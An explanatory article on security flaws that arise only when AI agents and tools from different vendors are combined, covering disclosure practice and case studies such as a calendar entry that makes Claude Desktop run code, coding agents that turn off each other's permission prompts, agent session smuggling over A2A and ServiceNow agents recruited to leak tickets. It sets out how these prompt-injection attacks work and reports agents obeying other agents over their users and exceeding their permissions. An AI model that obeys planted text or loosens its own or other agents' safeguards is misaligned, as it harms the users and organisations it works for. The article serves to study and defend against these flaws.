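# Who owns security flaws that exist only between products from different AI vendors

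## What is a security flaw that exists only between two products?

A security flaw, or vulnerability, is a condition in a computer system that lets someone do what the system's owner has forbidden, such as reading private files or running programs on another person's machine. Most flaws come from a programmer's mistake in one product, and the company that sells that product repairs them. An *interaction flaw* appears only when people run two or more products together. Each product works as its maker intended, but the combination lets an intruder in. Removing or changing any one of the products eliminates the flaw.

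MITRE's *CWE-435*, an entry in a public list of software weaknesses, covers errors between parts that behave correctly alone but incorrectly together. Its example dates from 1998, when Thomas Ptacek and Timothy Newsham showed that operating systems differed widely in how they handled unusual network packets. A program monitoring the network for attacks could not predict how the computer behind it would handle such a packet, and attackers used the difference to avoid detection. MITRE notes that weaknesses of this family "appear to be under-studied". It is unclear who owns such a flaw, because each maker can truthfully respond to a complaint that its own product works. AI systems from different companies now hand work to one another, so the question can come up much more often.

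### Agents and the standards that connect them

An *agent* is an AI system that takes actions through tools, whereas a plain chatbot only answers in text. A *tool* is any function that other software offers to the agent, such as searching a mailbox, making a payment or running a program. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) describes how agents work in a loop. A language model processes a body of text, called the context, and outputs a request to run a program on some input. A computing device runs the program, the output is added to the context, and the loop repeats with the longer text. A tool's output can therefore influence what the agent does next.

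The *vendor* is the company or project that makes and maintains a product. The *deployer* is the organisation or person who connects products and runs them together. Two standards have made it easy to connect products this way.

The *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, is the common way for agents to reach tools and data. A service describes its functions in a standard form, and any AI application that follows the standard can call them, so developers no longer build each connection from scratch. In *The risks in the protocol connecting AI to the digital world*, Olvera (2025) writes that Anthropic designed MCP for the narrow job of letting the desktop version of its assistant, Claude, reach local files and simple tools. Within a year people were using it to connect agents to e-mail and payment services, while many of the services were still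 adding authentication, the check that a request comes from the right account.

*Agent2Agent* (A2A) lets agents from different vendors find each other and pass tasks, much as MCP connects agents to tools. Google announced it in April 2025 and handed it that June to the Linux Foundation, a *protocol body* (an organisation that maintains a standard many vendors use). *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) describes the exchange. An agent publishes a card listing its skills and how callers must identify themselves. A second agent, the client, reads the card, proves its identity and sends a message. The first agent either answers at once or opens a task, which the client can follow until it finishes. The client sees only what the other agent returns, not its reasoning, memory or tools. Companies can therefore cooperate without showing each other their products, but neither side can inspect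 the other's agent for danger.

Each of these connections crosses a *trust boundary*, a point where data or requests pass from a less trusted party to a more trusted one and should be checked. Language models do this checking poorly. In *prompt injection*, an attacker places text in data that an agent will read, and the agent follows the text as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate. This can work because the model receives the recruiter's request and the CV as one run of text and predicts what comes next, with no internal distinction between instructions and data. Vendors can make these attacks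 less likely to succeed by filtering and training. Programmers found complete fixes for earlier attacks that passed data off as commands, but David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever find one for prompt injection.

### How a flaw normally gets reported and fixed

The *finder* is the person or team who discovers and reports a flaw. Most finders follow *coordinated disclosure*, in which they tell the vendor privately, allow time for a fix, and then publish. The agreed period of secrecy is the *embargo*. If several vendors are involved, or one doesn't answer, a neutral *coordinator* can run the process. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) in the United States, which has done this work since 1988.

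The flaw usually receives a *CVE ID* while the vendor and the finder are still drafting their announcements. This is a number in an international catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, and the catalogue entry appears once the flaw is public. The number lets everyone confirm they are discussing the same flaw. For example, CVE-2014-0160 is Heartbleed, a flaw in an encryption library. The organisations allowed to assign these numbers are called *CVE Numbering Authorities* (CNAs), and many of them are vendors that number flaws in their own products.

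The usual disclosure process assumes that a flaw belongs to a particular product. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), a vulnerability is an instance of one or more weaknesses "in a Product". CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) defines the term more broadly and lists "unexpected interactions between systems" among the possible causes. Even so, its usual process begins with the finder locating the vendor of the vulnerable product.

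### A test for interaction flaws

Two conditions together mark out an interaction flaw:

- **Removal.** Taking away either product, or making a suitable change to either one alone, removes the flaw.
- **Conformity.** Each product still meets its own specification while the flaw is present.

The removal test alone is too broad. Suppose a photo program uses a library that crashes on malformed images and lets an attacker take over. Dropping the library fixes the problem, and so does rewriting the photo program to avoid it. But the library was supposed to handle malformed images safely, so this is an ordinary bug that belongs to the library's developer. The conformity test alone is also too broad, because a single product can meet a badly written specification and still be dangerous by itself.

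The condition that each product conform to its specification is the less reliable of the two. MITRE also reserves the term "interaction error" for products that behave according to specification, but concedes that the distinction is unclear where an informal standard contradicts the written one, or where a practice is widely used without any standard. Much agent software is in that position. Often the closest thing to a specification is the vendor's own documentation, and a vendor that can revise it after a complaint can make almost any behaviour count as "as designed". A fair test would hold the vendor to what it had published before it received the report.

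### An invented example: the mail agent and the code agent

Suppose a firm buys agent A from one vendor and agent B from another. A reads the firm's incoming mail, including mail from strangers, and can pass tasks to other agents, but it cannot run code. B can run code on the firm's servers, but it accepts tasks only from A.

A's vendor has considered hostile mail. The worst it can do, tested alone, is make A write a misleading summary. B's vendor has considered strangers too, and shut them out: B refuses any caller except A. The firm connects the two so that staff can mail in a request for a report and have the figures computed automatically. Then:

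1. An outsider sends a mail containing a sentence that asks for a certain script to run as part of routine maintenance.
2. A reads the mail. The prompt injection succeeds, and A treats the sentence as a job to pass on.
3. A sends B the task under its own, perfectly valid, identity.
4. B checks who is calling, finds that it is A, and runs the script.

The outsider now runs code on the firm's servers without having broken a password or exploited a programming error. The attack needs both agents, because A gives strangers a route to B and B runs the code. Changing either agent would prevent it. A could refuse to pass on tasks that originate in outside mail, or B could ask a member of staff before running anything. But either change would remove some of the convenience the firm bought the agents for, and neither vendor has much reason to volunteer to make one.

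A fell for the trick, so one could blame its vendor. The vendor can reply that nobody can promise a model that never falls for such tricks, and that it therefore kept A away from code, which is the sort of precaution security people recommend. A critic could still argue that an agent strangers can mislead should not give orders to other agents. B's vendor can say that it restricted access to a single known caller, though one could answer that knowing who sent a task does not show where the task originated. These arguments are all reasonable, so someone who finds the flaw has no obvious vendor to report it to.

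### Why testing each product alone cannot settle the matter

The safety property "no outsider can cause code to run" may hold for A and for B separately, yet not hold when the two are joined. Safety in this sense is not *compositional*, meaning that it does not always carry over from the parts to the whole.

Franco and Gershenson prove the point with a small construction. For each number k, they define a sender that only sends k, and a receiver that runs a dangerous program if it receives k and otherwise stops. Every sender is harmless alone, and so is every receiver, because no message arrives. Together, sender i and receiver j are dangerous exactly when i equals j.

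A second, more practical result is that approving products one by one cannot separate the safe pairs from the unsafe ones, however thorough the examiner. Suppose an authority wanted a list of approved agents such that a pair is safe exactly when both members are on the list. Sender 1 and receiver 2 are a safe pair, so both must be listed. Sender 2 and receiver 1 are also a safe pair, so they must be listed too. The list then includes both sender 1 and receiver 1, which are dangerous together, so no such list can exist.

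The construction is artificial because the receivers contain a deliberate trap. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a version without one. Two agents each have a different capability, and a forbidden result becomes reachable only when both capabilities are present, much as the outsider in the mail example needs both a way in and a machine that runs code. Spera acknowledges that the counterexample is deliberately minimal and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. In 1987, Daryl McCullough showed that when two secure systems are connected, the combined system may not meet several standard definitions of security that each system meets alone. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) recounts that McCullough proposed a replacement property, *restrictiveness*, for systems that people intend to connect. Some security properties can therefore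 survive connection, but ensuring that the whole is safe requires either choosing such a property or examining the combined system. The proofs also do not show how often real pairs of products become unsafe when connected.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers call what happened to agent A a confused deputy problem. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an example from Tymshare, an American company that rented out computer time in the 1970s. Its customers could use a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics, and the company's billing records were in the same directory. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system allowed the compiler to write there because of that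 permission, and the billing records were lost.

Hardy has trouble finding anyone to blame. The code that wrote debugging output to the file a customer named was correct when its programmers wrote it. It became wrong later, when somebody gave the compiler its extra permission for an unrelated and sensible reason. The compiler acted for both the customer and the company, with some authority from each, but could not specify which authority it was using for which file. Hardy therefore calls it a "confused deputy". Tymshare first added a way for the compiler to switch between its two authorities, but this soon proved too crude. Hardy favours the *capability*, a token that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. A customer who lacks a token for the billing file cannot get the compiler to access it.

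Agent A is such a deputy: it has the firm's permission to give B orders, and it reads text from strangers. The problem is worse than it was at Tymshare, partly because Tymshare could change its permissions, its operating system and its compiler's behaviour on its own, whereas A and B belong to companies that may be competitors. A language model is also, in David C's phrase, an "inherently confusable deputy", so designers have to limit what a confused agent can do. One rule he passes on is that a model reading material from some party should drop to that party's privileges, so A would lose the right to command B as soon as it read a stranger's mail. But B's vendor cannot enforce the rule from its side unless A truthfully reports what it has read.

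### Three other flaws that look similar

Three common kinds of flaw affect many vendors but have clearer owners than an interaction flaw does. People often describe these, too, as problems "between" vendors.

*A bug in shared code* reaches many products through the same faulty library. CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD* calls this a vertical supply chain, in which the library's maker originates the fix and every downstream vendor has to build it into its own product and send out an update. The work may take a long time, but everyone knows it starts with the library's maker. The CVE Program gives the bug one number, however many products contain it.

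A flaw can lie in a shared specification, so that even products that follow it faithfully are vulnerable. If there is no secure way to follow the specification, the CVE Program again assigns a single number. If there is a secure way, each vulnerable implementation gets its own number. CERT/CC still counts a 2002 case in SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment, among the most complex it has handled, because a fault in a specification or its reference implementation usually requires repairs to every product that supports the feature.

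Vendors who share no code can still make the same mistake independently, for instance by copying an unsafe example from a tutorial. CERT/CC once found more than 23,000 Android apps that left their encrypted connections open to interception, and dealt with thousands of vendors, each of which had its own app to fix.

The removal condition usually distinguishes these from an interaction flaw. An Android app with a broken encrypted connection stays broken whatever other vendors do with theirs, while agent B is safe again once agent A is removed. An interaction flaw is hardest to distinguish from a fault in a shared specification. If A and B communicate through a standard that doesn't specify who must check where a task came from, one observer will blame the standard and another will blame the pairing.

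### What it means to own a flaw

"Owning" a flaw involves three duties. The first is to take the report, which means receiving the finder's message, confirming the flaw and telling the others who need to know. The second is to make the fix, which means changing a product, or the connection between products, so that the attack stops working. The third is to bear the losses, which means paying for the harm already done and accepting whatever the fix takes away.

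For an ordinary flaw, the vendor is the natural candidate for all three duties, although the law may let it pass some of the cost to customers. CERT/CC observes that the vendor is usually best placed to correct a flaw at its origin. An interaction flaw has no single origin, and the duties can fall to different parties. In the mail example, a coordinator could take the report but be unable to alter either agent. B's vendor might have the easiest fix yet have broken no promise to anyone, while the firm has suffered the damage.

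Both vendors may also blame the firm, since it connected A to B. They could borrow CERT/CC's distinction between a product and an *instance*, which is one particular installation of it. A careless permission setting can make an instance vulnerable even when the product is sound. This argument has some force if the firm ignored a warning. It is much weaker if the firm connected the two products in the way their vendors advertised and its only available remedy is to disconnect them.

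CERT/CC has already dealt with a flaw that had no one to receive the report. It warned publicly that machine-learning systems trained by gradient descent, the standard method, can be tricked into misclassifying their inputs. The method's inventors could not repair other people's systems, and nobody had a list of the developers who used it. An interaction flaw is difficult for a different reason: the finder can name every party involved, but each of them can decline the report.

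## Which such flaws have been found between AI products, and what did the vendors say?

In February 2026 researchers demonstrated an attack much like the one on the invented firm with its mail agent and code agent. They used a calendar entry instead of a hostile email, and the attack worked against products that thousands of people had installed. Other researchers have reported similar failures since 2025. All of this evidence comes from researchers' demonstrations, so we can infer little from it about how often criminals use such methods.

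### A calendar entry that runs code

In *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, the browser-security company LayerX described a failure involving three products. Anthropic's Claude Desktop works with whatever tools the user has installed. One tool gives Claude access to Google Calendar. Another, Desktop Commander, comes from an independent developer and lets Claude run commands on the user's computer. Users can install tools like these, called desktop extensions, from Anthropic's marketplace with one click.

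Each product did its job. Google Calendar stored an event and supplied its text on request. Desktop Commander ran the command it received. Claude worked out what the user wanted and chose tools to do it, which is why people use the application.

LayerX's researchers wrote a calendar event that asked for someone to download a program from the internet and run it. They hid nothing and used no special phrasing. They then vaguely told Claude to look at the latest events and deal with them. A human assistant would have taken this as a request to sort out the schedule, but Claude took the event's text as its task and passed the job to the extension, which ran the program with all the privileges of the user's account. The researchers think the root problem is that no fixed rule stops Claude from moving data from a source that strangers can write to into a tool that runs code.

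LayerX said the flaw affected 50 extensions and more than 10,000 users, but didn't explain how it arrived at either figure. Its researchers also scored the flaw 10 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the usual scale of severity. BeyondMachines, a security news site, noted that the flaw had no CVE ID.

LayerX reported its findings to Anthropic before publishing them on 9 February 2026. It does not mention contacting Google or the developer of Desktop Commander, so it apparently thought Claude was what needed fixing.

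Anthropic declined to fix the flaw. *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*, in Infosecurity Magazine, quotes its reply that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model", meaning the attacks a vendor undertakes to defend against. Anthropic said Claude Desktop's MCP connection is a tool for local software development and works inside the user's own environment. Users decide which MCP tools to run and what permissions to grant, it said, and the tools can reach only what those permissions allow. Anthropic added that the attack works only on someone who deliberately installed these tools and let them run without asking first, and that people should take the same care with MCP tools as with any other third-party software.

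In CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026), Anthropic spokesperson Jennifer Martinez said that because users control both the tools and the permissions, the security boundary is "defined by the user's configuration choices" and by the controls already on their machines. She added that all language models are susceptible to prompt injection and that Anthropic and the rest of the industry are working on it. CSO Online found no one, including Anthropic, who disputed the facts.

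This flaw meets the removal condition, because without the calendar connection the stranger's text wouldn't arrive by this route, and without Desktop Commander nothing would execute it. Anthropic could break the chain by making Claude ask first, and so could the developer of Desktop Commander. Google could do much less, at most screening events for suspicious text, because a calendar has to pass on what people write in it.

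Conformity is harder to judge. Claude Desktop behaved as Anthropic says it should, but Briefly's *Claude add-on turns Google Calendar into malware courier*, a summary of a press article, reports that the extensions were marketed as sandboxed, meaning confined to a restricted part of the computer. LayerX found that they ran without a sandbox. If the marketing came before the report, Claude Desktop fell short of its published description, and on that point the flaw is Anthropic's. A sandbox might not have prevented this attack, though, since people install Desktop Commander so that Claude can act on their computer. The case passes if the specification is Anthropic's account of a local development tool, but it is doubtful if the specification is the marketing.

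### Coding agents that unlock each other

Many programmers keep two or more coding agents, such as Microsoft's GitHub Copilot and Anthropic's Claude Code, on the same machine. These agents write and edit files, and they normally ask the user before doing anything risky. Security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a prompt injection could make Copilot edit its own settings file so that it stopped asking. Well-designed agents now refuse to change their own settings.

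In September 2025 Rehberger showed how to get around this protection, as the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reported in *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*. An agent that is barred from changing its own settings can still change another agent's, because it treats them as ordinary files. A single hostile text injected into Copilot could therefore make it loosen the restrictions on Claude Code, which could then do the same for Copilot, leaving the programmer with two agents that no longer ask permission.

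Willison's account mentions no reply from GitHub or Anthropic, no fix and no CVE ID. Rehberger wrote that the attack was possible with the tools and default settings at the time and "not well mitigated across the board". In March 2026, David Kaplan's *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents* reported that the technique still worked even as agents' own protections improved. Kaplan learned of Rehberger's work only after writing up the experiments, so two people found the same flaw within six months, which suggests that the first report was not widely known.

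This is the clearest example of an interaction flaw in the group. The ban on an agent changing its own settings works when only one agent is on the machine but fails when there are two, even though each agent still follows the ban exactly as its vendor wrote it. Either vendor could fix the problem for its own customers by making its agent leave other agents' settings alone and reject changes to its own settings that no human confirmed.

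The first of those measures requires each vendor to keep track of where every rival stores its settings, including new agents as they appear. The second scales better because it concerns only one product. But it means treating any program that runs under the user's account as untrusted, including the editor the user opens to change settings by hand. Willison resolved to run agents inside a locked-down container, a sealed-off part of the machine. That would work without either vendor's help, but the deployer would have to set it up.

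### A hostile agent in a long conversation

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied agents that exchange messages over A2A, whereas the coding agents affected each other only through files. In its demonstration, the user's financial assistant consulted a malicious research assistant for market news.

A2A allows an exchange to run over many messages, with both sides retaining the earlier ones. The financial assistant used this feature properly when it sent a question and then answered the questions the other agent sent back. Unit 42 calls the attack *agent session smuggling* because the hostile agent slips extra messages in between the first request and the final answer.

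In one trial the research assistant asked a series of harmless-looking follow-up questions, and the financial assistant gradually revealed its instructions, its list of tools and the user's entire conversation with it. Its log contained seventeen entries between the request for news and the reply. In another trial the research assistant got the financial assistant to buy ten shares the user had never asked for. This second attack assumes that the intruder already knows what tools the financial assistant has, perhaps from the first attack. In both trials, an ordinary chat window would have shown the user only a summary of the news.

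Unit 42 did not blame any vendor. It states that the research "does not reveal any vulnerability in the A2A protocol itself", because any protocol that lets agents hold a conversation would carry the same risk wherever agents trust each other by default. It shared the findings with the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies, but doesn't mention any vendor response, patch or CVE ID. It had not seen anyone use the method in a real attack.

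The demonstration is not an interaction flaw under the two-part test. Removing the research assistant stops the attack, but removing the attacker would stop any attack. The research assistant also does not conform to any specification that an honest vendor would publish. The obvious product to fix is the financial assistant, which should not have bought shares on another agent's word.

The case would pass, however, if the research assistant came from a respectable vendor and had been manipulated by a prompt injection on a web page, because both products would then be working as designed. Unit 42 does not test this version, but it warns about trusted agents that an attacker has subverted. One of its recommended defences is a cryptographic signature on the card an agent uses to introduce itself. Unit 42 concedes that a signature proves the agent's identity but does not protect against a genuine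 agent under someone else's influence.

Unit 42's other defences are on the user's side of the conversation. It considers the most effective one to be having a person approve any sensitive action through a channel the model can't write to, such as a phone notification. The client agent could also record the user's original request and end the conversation when the other agent strays from it. Unit 42 rates the danger lower where one administrator controls all the agents.

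### When one vendor makes all the agents

A case at ServiceNow shows that having a single administrator does not remove the danger. The company sells software that large organisations use to manage internal requests, and its Now Assist product adds AI agents. Aaron Costello, then head of security research at the security company AppOmni, tested two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents. One reads and summarises support tickets, the other can read, create and change records, and both work as described.

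Costello created a low-privilege account that could open tickets but not read other people's. He used it to open a ticket containing instructions for any agent that read it. When an administrator asked the first agent to process the ticket, that agent called the second, which copied the text of a confidential ticket into Costello's. The agents could do this because they ran with the privileges of the administrator who started them, not Costello's. In other trials, he got agents to promote a user to administrator and to send records out by email. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

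Three default settings allowed the recruitment: the language model supported searching for other agents, the platform put agents on the same channel into one team, and it marked each newly published agent as discoverable. Customers often didn't notice that their agents had been grouped.

Costello contacted ServiceNow in 2025, before AppOmni published the work that November. ServiceNow confirmed that the behaviour was intended and clarified its documentation. According to TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider*, ServiceNow said it would change nothing else. Costello agreed that the behaviour was intended, and found it alarming for that reason. "It isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior," he told The Hacker News (2025).

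The case meets both conditions if each agent counts as a product. But ServiceNow makes both agents, the platform beneath them and the default settings, so it was clear where to send the report. A vendor can evidently reply "it works as intended" even when there is no second vendor to blame. Anthropic gave a similar reply in a dispute over MCP itself, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*.

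Google behaved differently in a comparable position. In *I'll Just Call You*, a report for the company Pillar Security, Dan Lisichkin (2026) examined the public code repository of Google's own kit for building agents. One agent there sorted contributions from the public, and another obeyed only trusted members of the project. But the sorting agent posted its comments from a trusted account, so a stranger who misled it could make it call the other agent. This is similar to the mail example, except that the second agent checks the caller's identity, and the attack passes that check because the call really does come from a trusted account.

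Lisichkin reported the problem on 2 June 2026. Google accepted the report the next day and later hardened the repository. It credited him but paid no reward, saying a human would still have had to approve any malicious change. The weekend after the discovery, Google's developers had added new automation with the same weakness, which let an agent open to the public trigger a code-writing agent with more valuable credentials. Lisichkin wrote that "the compromise lived in the seams" and considered each part of the system defensible on its own.

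Google was both the vendor and the deployer, so an intruder would have damaged its own project. ServiceNow's customers run the agents, and they are the ones who would lose data. This may explain much of the difference in the two companies' responses. Another difference is that agents' ability to find each other is a selling point for ServiceNow, whereas Google gave up little by restricting a few scripts.

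### Reports that led to patches

Vendors have also repaired flaws that involved someone else's product. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, and 1Password makes a password manager that people can open on the web. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes how a calendar invitation could make Comet enter the vault of a user who was logged in to 1Password, display the stored passwords and send them to the attacker. In a more severe version, The Decoder reports, the agent changed the account's password and collected the details needed to take over the account. 1Password is designed to show logged-in users their secrets in their browser, as it did here.

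Zenity reported its findings to both Perplexity and 1Password. The dates here come from Intelligibberish's blog article *Your AI Browser Can Steal Your Passwords via a Calendar Invite* (2026). Perplexity was told on 22 October 2025, and on 23 January 2026 it blocked the agent's access to files on the user's computer. Zenity got around the block within four days, and a second patch was effective from 13 February. Perplexity also made Comet ask for confirmation more often before sensitive actions and let companies switch the agent off on chosen sites. 1Password issued an advisory with extra protective settings on 30 January, though the researchers had not broken its software.

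Stealing the passwords required both products, but Comet was unsafe even without 1Password, because a similar invitation made it open files on the user's disk and send them elsewhere. The underlying flaw therefore fails the removal condition and belongs to Perplexity. 1Password's advisory is the more interesting response on ownership, because the company found something useful to change even though its product had worked correctly.

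The largest set of patches came from code editors. The Hacker News (2025) reported in December that the researcher Ari Marzouk had found more than thirty flaws during six months of research on editors with AI agents. He named the flaws IDEsaster, and twenty-four of them received CVE IDs. Tom's Hardware's *Critical flaws found in AI development tools are dubbed an 'IDEsaster'* lists Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Gemini CLI and Claude Code among the affected products and mentions further advisories from Amazon Web Services.

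Code editors have long had features that act automatically on the files in a project. These were safe enough while a person decided what went into the files. But an agent can read hostile text and then write files by itself, and when the old features act on those files, they can leak data or run code. Marzouk complains that the makers of AI editors "effectively ignore the base software" when they consider possible attacks.

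An old editor feature combined with a new agent looks much like an interaction flaw, because the feature works as it always did and removing the agent removes the danger. Yet vendors took responsibility for these flaws, probably because a company such as Cursor sells the editor and agent as a single product and so can't say that the customer combined them. That doesn't explain the listed flaws in add-ons such as Cline, which users install in another company's editor. The makers of those add-ons at least knew which editor they were building for.

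### Did the user choose the combination?

Anthropic's defence is that the deployer made the choice, and the facts of the calendar case partly support it. The security company Geordie AI notes that Claude Desktop cannot run code when first installed. The user has to enable both the calendar connection and the tool that runs commands. If Anthropic is right about the prompts, the user must also have told Claude to stop asking for permission. Similarly, few people would blame an operating system's maker for what happens after a customer installs a remote-control program and turns off its warnings.

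Vendors can also say that no one could vet every combination. Fifty extensions make 1,225 possible pairs, not counting longer chains. Roy Ben Alta, head of the AI company Oakie.ai, told CSO Online that agents are meant to chain actions together, so the remedy has to be control over what an organisation deploys. Steven Eric Fisher, a former head of cybersecurity at Walmart, added that without a common standard for agents' permissions, a vendor could only improvise its own rules.

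The people who found these flaws reply that vendors make dangerous combinations easy to assemble and hard to notice. In a separate advisory, Geordie AI found that one-click installation lets people accumulate extensions without any security review, and that a marketplace may lead them to assume someone has vetted its extensions. An employer may not know the extensions are installed. Rock Lambros, who runs the security firm RockCyber, objects that Anthropic had already built a sandbox for Claude Code. He thinks that once the company released Desktop Extensions without one, it could no longer argue that agents simply work this way.

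LayerX writes that the attack needs no confirmation from the user, but Anthropic says this is true only for users who had given permission in advance. LayerX does not state which permission settings its researchers used. If they had switched off the permission prompts, the user bears more of the responsibility, and "zero-click", LayerX's term for an attack that needs no action by the victim, is an overstatement. If Claude skipped the prompts by default, most of Anthropic's argument fails.

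Roy Paz, LayerX's principal researcher, told CSO Online that Perplexity's Comet browser, OpenAI's Atlas and Microsoft's Copilot all asked before going beyond the user's instruction, while Claude did not. That would make the flaw a result of one company's design decision rather than something inherent to agents. But the comparison with Comet calls for caution, because Zenity had found that a calendar invitation could make Comet send out files and passwords, and Perplexity tightened the browser's confirmations only in response.

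The defence is weaker in the other cases. ServiceNow customers who accepted the default settings got agents that could recruit each other, which the customers had not chosen. AppOmni does note that the attacks succeed only if the agents' tools are allowed to act without supervision, so an organisation that required approval for powerful tools would have been safe. A programmer who installed two coding agents chose both, but had no reason to suspect from either one that it could disable the other's safeguards. ServiceNow has since published clearer documentation, which makes later customers more responsible than earlier ones.

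Even in the calendar case, the user approved the two tools separately, not the use of one tool's data in the other. Someone may sensibly let Claude read a calendar and run commands without agreeing that a stranger's invitation may supply the commands. Claude decides to combine the tools while it works, and the user may learn of it only afterwards. This also weakens the point about 1,225 pairs, because Anthropic would not have to examine each one. It could label every extension by whether outsiders can write what it reads and whether it can run code, and have Claude ask before passing anything from an extension that outsiders can write to into one that can run code.

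Such a question would interrupt legitimate work, and people who have already turned off one set of prompts may well click through another. Paz thinks a proper repair would take weeks and require a full redesign, though he was judging Anthropic's software from outside. Still, if a prompt named both the calendar entry and the command that entry was about to trigger, users would be deciding on the combination. Neither Google nor the developer of Desktop Commander could provide such a prompt, because neither can see the other's half of the exchange.

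## How readily do agents that pass their own tests fail together?

Those demonstrations cannot show how often connected agents fail. Controlled experiments can, at least for the agents and tasks they cover.

Early work concerned deliberate misuse. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a 2024 study in which Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt showed that an attacker could combine individually safe models to complete harmful tasks that neither model completed reliably alone. Later experiments mostly involve legitimate use, either with an outsider planting something for the agents to find or with no interference. Failures are common in these experiments, though the rates vary widely by task. Hardly any of the experiments connect models from different vendors.

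### Does an agent obey another agent when it would refuse a person?

In *The Dark Side of LLMs* (July 2025), Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues gave 18 models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral, a command line and tried to make them install malicious software. Seventeen complied when a user asked directly, and fifteen complied when the request was in hidden text in a document they retrieved. All eighteen complied when another agent read such a document and passed them the command.

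The finding that models do for another agent what they refuse to do for a person rests on very few models. Only one had refused the user every time, and only three had resisted the document. Lupinacci and colleagues also counted a model as vulnerable if it gave in once in up to 18 attempts, so the totals are a poor measure of how often each model fails. The wording differed too. The attacker's text was full of urgent, manipulative phrasing, whereas the first agent passed only the bare command to the second. The models may have been reacting to suspicious wording as much as to who was asking.

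A smaller trial on three of the models had the opposite result. When the tool was meant only for testing network connections, the attack still worked through the user and the document but failed through the second agent, which picked out the network address and ignored the rest. The attack through that agent worked again when the tool was a file-search program that can launch other programs.

El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *The Interlocutor Effect*, gave four older models invented personal records and changed one sentence of the prompt, which said whether a person or an AI agent would receive the answer. Across 222 scenarios, the share of answers that leaked personal data rose from 83.3% when the recipient was a person to 94.8% when it was an agent. The scenarios were deliberately hostile, and in a gentler test the models leaked 12% of the time. The difference almost vanished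 (82.6% against 83.1%) when the models had to answer in JSON, a structured format that A2A uses. In a follow-up on GPT-4o, calling the recipient a human software engineer also increased leaks, and the experiment could not separate that effect from the effect of calling it an agent. A similar check on Llama 3.3 found no reliable effect.

In *PowerBench*, a larger test from October 2026, Martorell, Brau and colleagues found the opposite. They sent 24 models, half American and half Chinese, requests for help in gaining power or taking it from someone else. Each request came in two versions, one of which identified the user as an AI agent. The odds of a refusal were roughly twice as high for that version, and the gap was wider among more capable models. But the models had no tools, answered a single message and had their reasoning switched off, so the test is weak evidence of how an agent would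 behave in the middle of a job.

These results may conflict less than they seem to. In *PowerBench*, the AI agent asks for something for itself, while in the malware test, the second agent gets an order from a colleague it was set up to serve. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) found that the sender's role matters a good deal. Models accepted a false report in 102 of 120 trials when a helper agent returned it as a tool result, but in only 18 of 39 when a peer sent the same text as a message.

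### Delegating to a weaker agent

Wang and Mannby's main experiment used two commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Both can start *sub-agents*, helpers that take over part of a task and often run on a cheaper model. The researchers wrote 180 questions about invented facts and put the genuine record for each in a folder, along with forgeries that contradicted it. The clues to every forgery were that it was older than the record it claimed to correct and lacked a reference line that genuine records had.

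A bundle of five forged documents misled Claude Code's lead model, Opus 5, on 1 of 180 questions when it read the files itself, and on 75 when it had to have the weaker Haiku 4.5 read them. Codex's errors likewise rose from 0 to 44 on a different forgery, a note signed by a supposed senior archivist. With a sub-agent as strong as the lead model, the errors fell back to 0 or 1.

How well the lead models resisted depended on the forgery, however. Working alone, Codex's lead model accepted a forged notice of correction in 172 of 180 cases, and Claude Code's did so in 31. Wang and Mannby chose forgeries that only a careful reader would catch, and they forced the delegation. The attack did not work in a code repository, where a single search was enough to check a claim. An explicit instruction to the reader, the usual form of prompt injection, failed everywhere they tried it.

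These agents also probably had not passed their own tests. The five-document bundle misled Haiku 4.5, working alone, 136 times in 180, and the archivist's note misled Codex's cheaper model 58 times. This looks more like a weak component than an interaction flaw, and whoever chose that component is the obvious party to replace it. But anyone who had tested only the lead model would have expected almost no errors.

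The lead model also contributed to the failures. Haiku's report mentioned the forgery's missing provenance in 96 of the 180 cases, and Opus 5 still accepted the false claim in 21 of those. In a smaller trial, telling the lead model that the files might be unreliable cut the errors from 15 in 40 to 1 in 40, so a one-sentence warning from the deployer may prevent many of these errors. Wang and Mannby did not notify either vendor, reasoning that the type of attack was not new and that defenders had more to gain from publication.

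### Teams that fail without an attacker

Srinivasan and colleagues compared single agents with teams when there was no attacker. They asked five Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. Each model did the job alone and as a team of one manager and eight programmers, about 30 times each way.

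The teams' programs missed more patients than the single agents' programs did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team, and with Sonnet 4.6 it was about 1 point lower. In a second task, a news recommender that had to balance misinformation against page views, the gap between team and single agent was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 points for the other models. Neither a model's behaviour alone nor its behaviour in a team on another task would have predicted these results.

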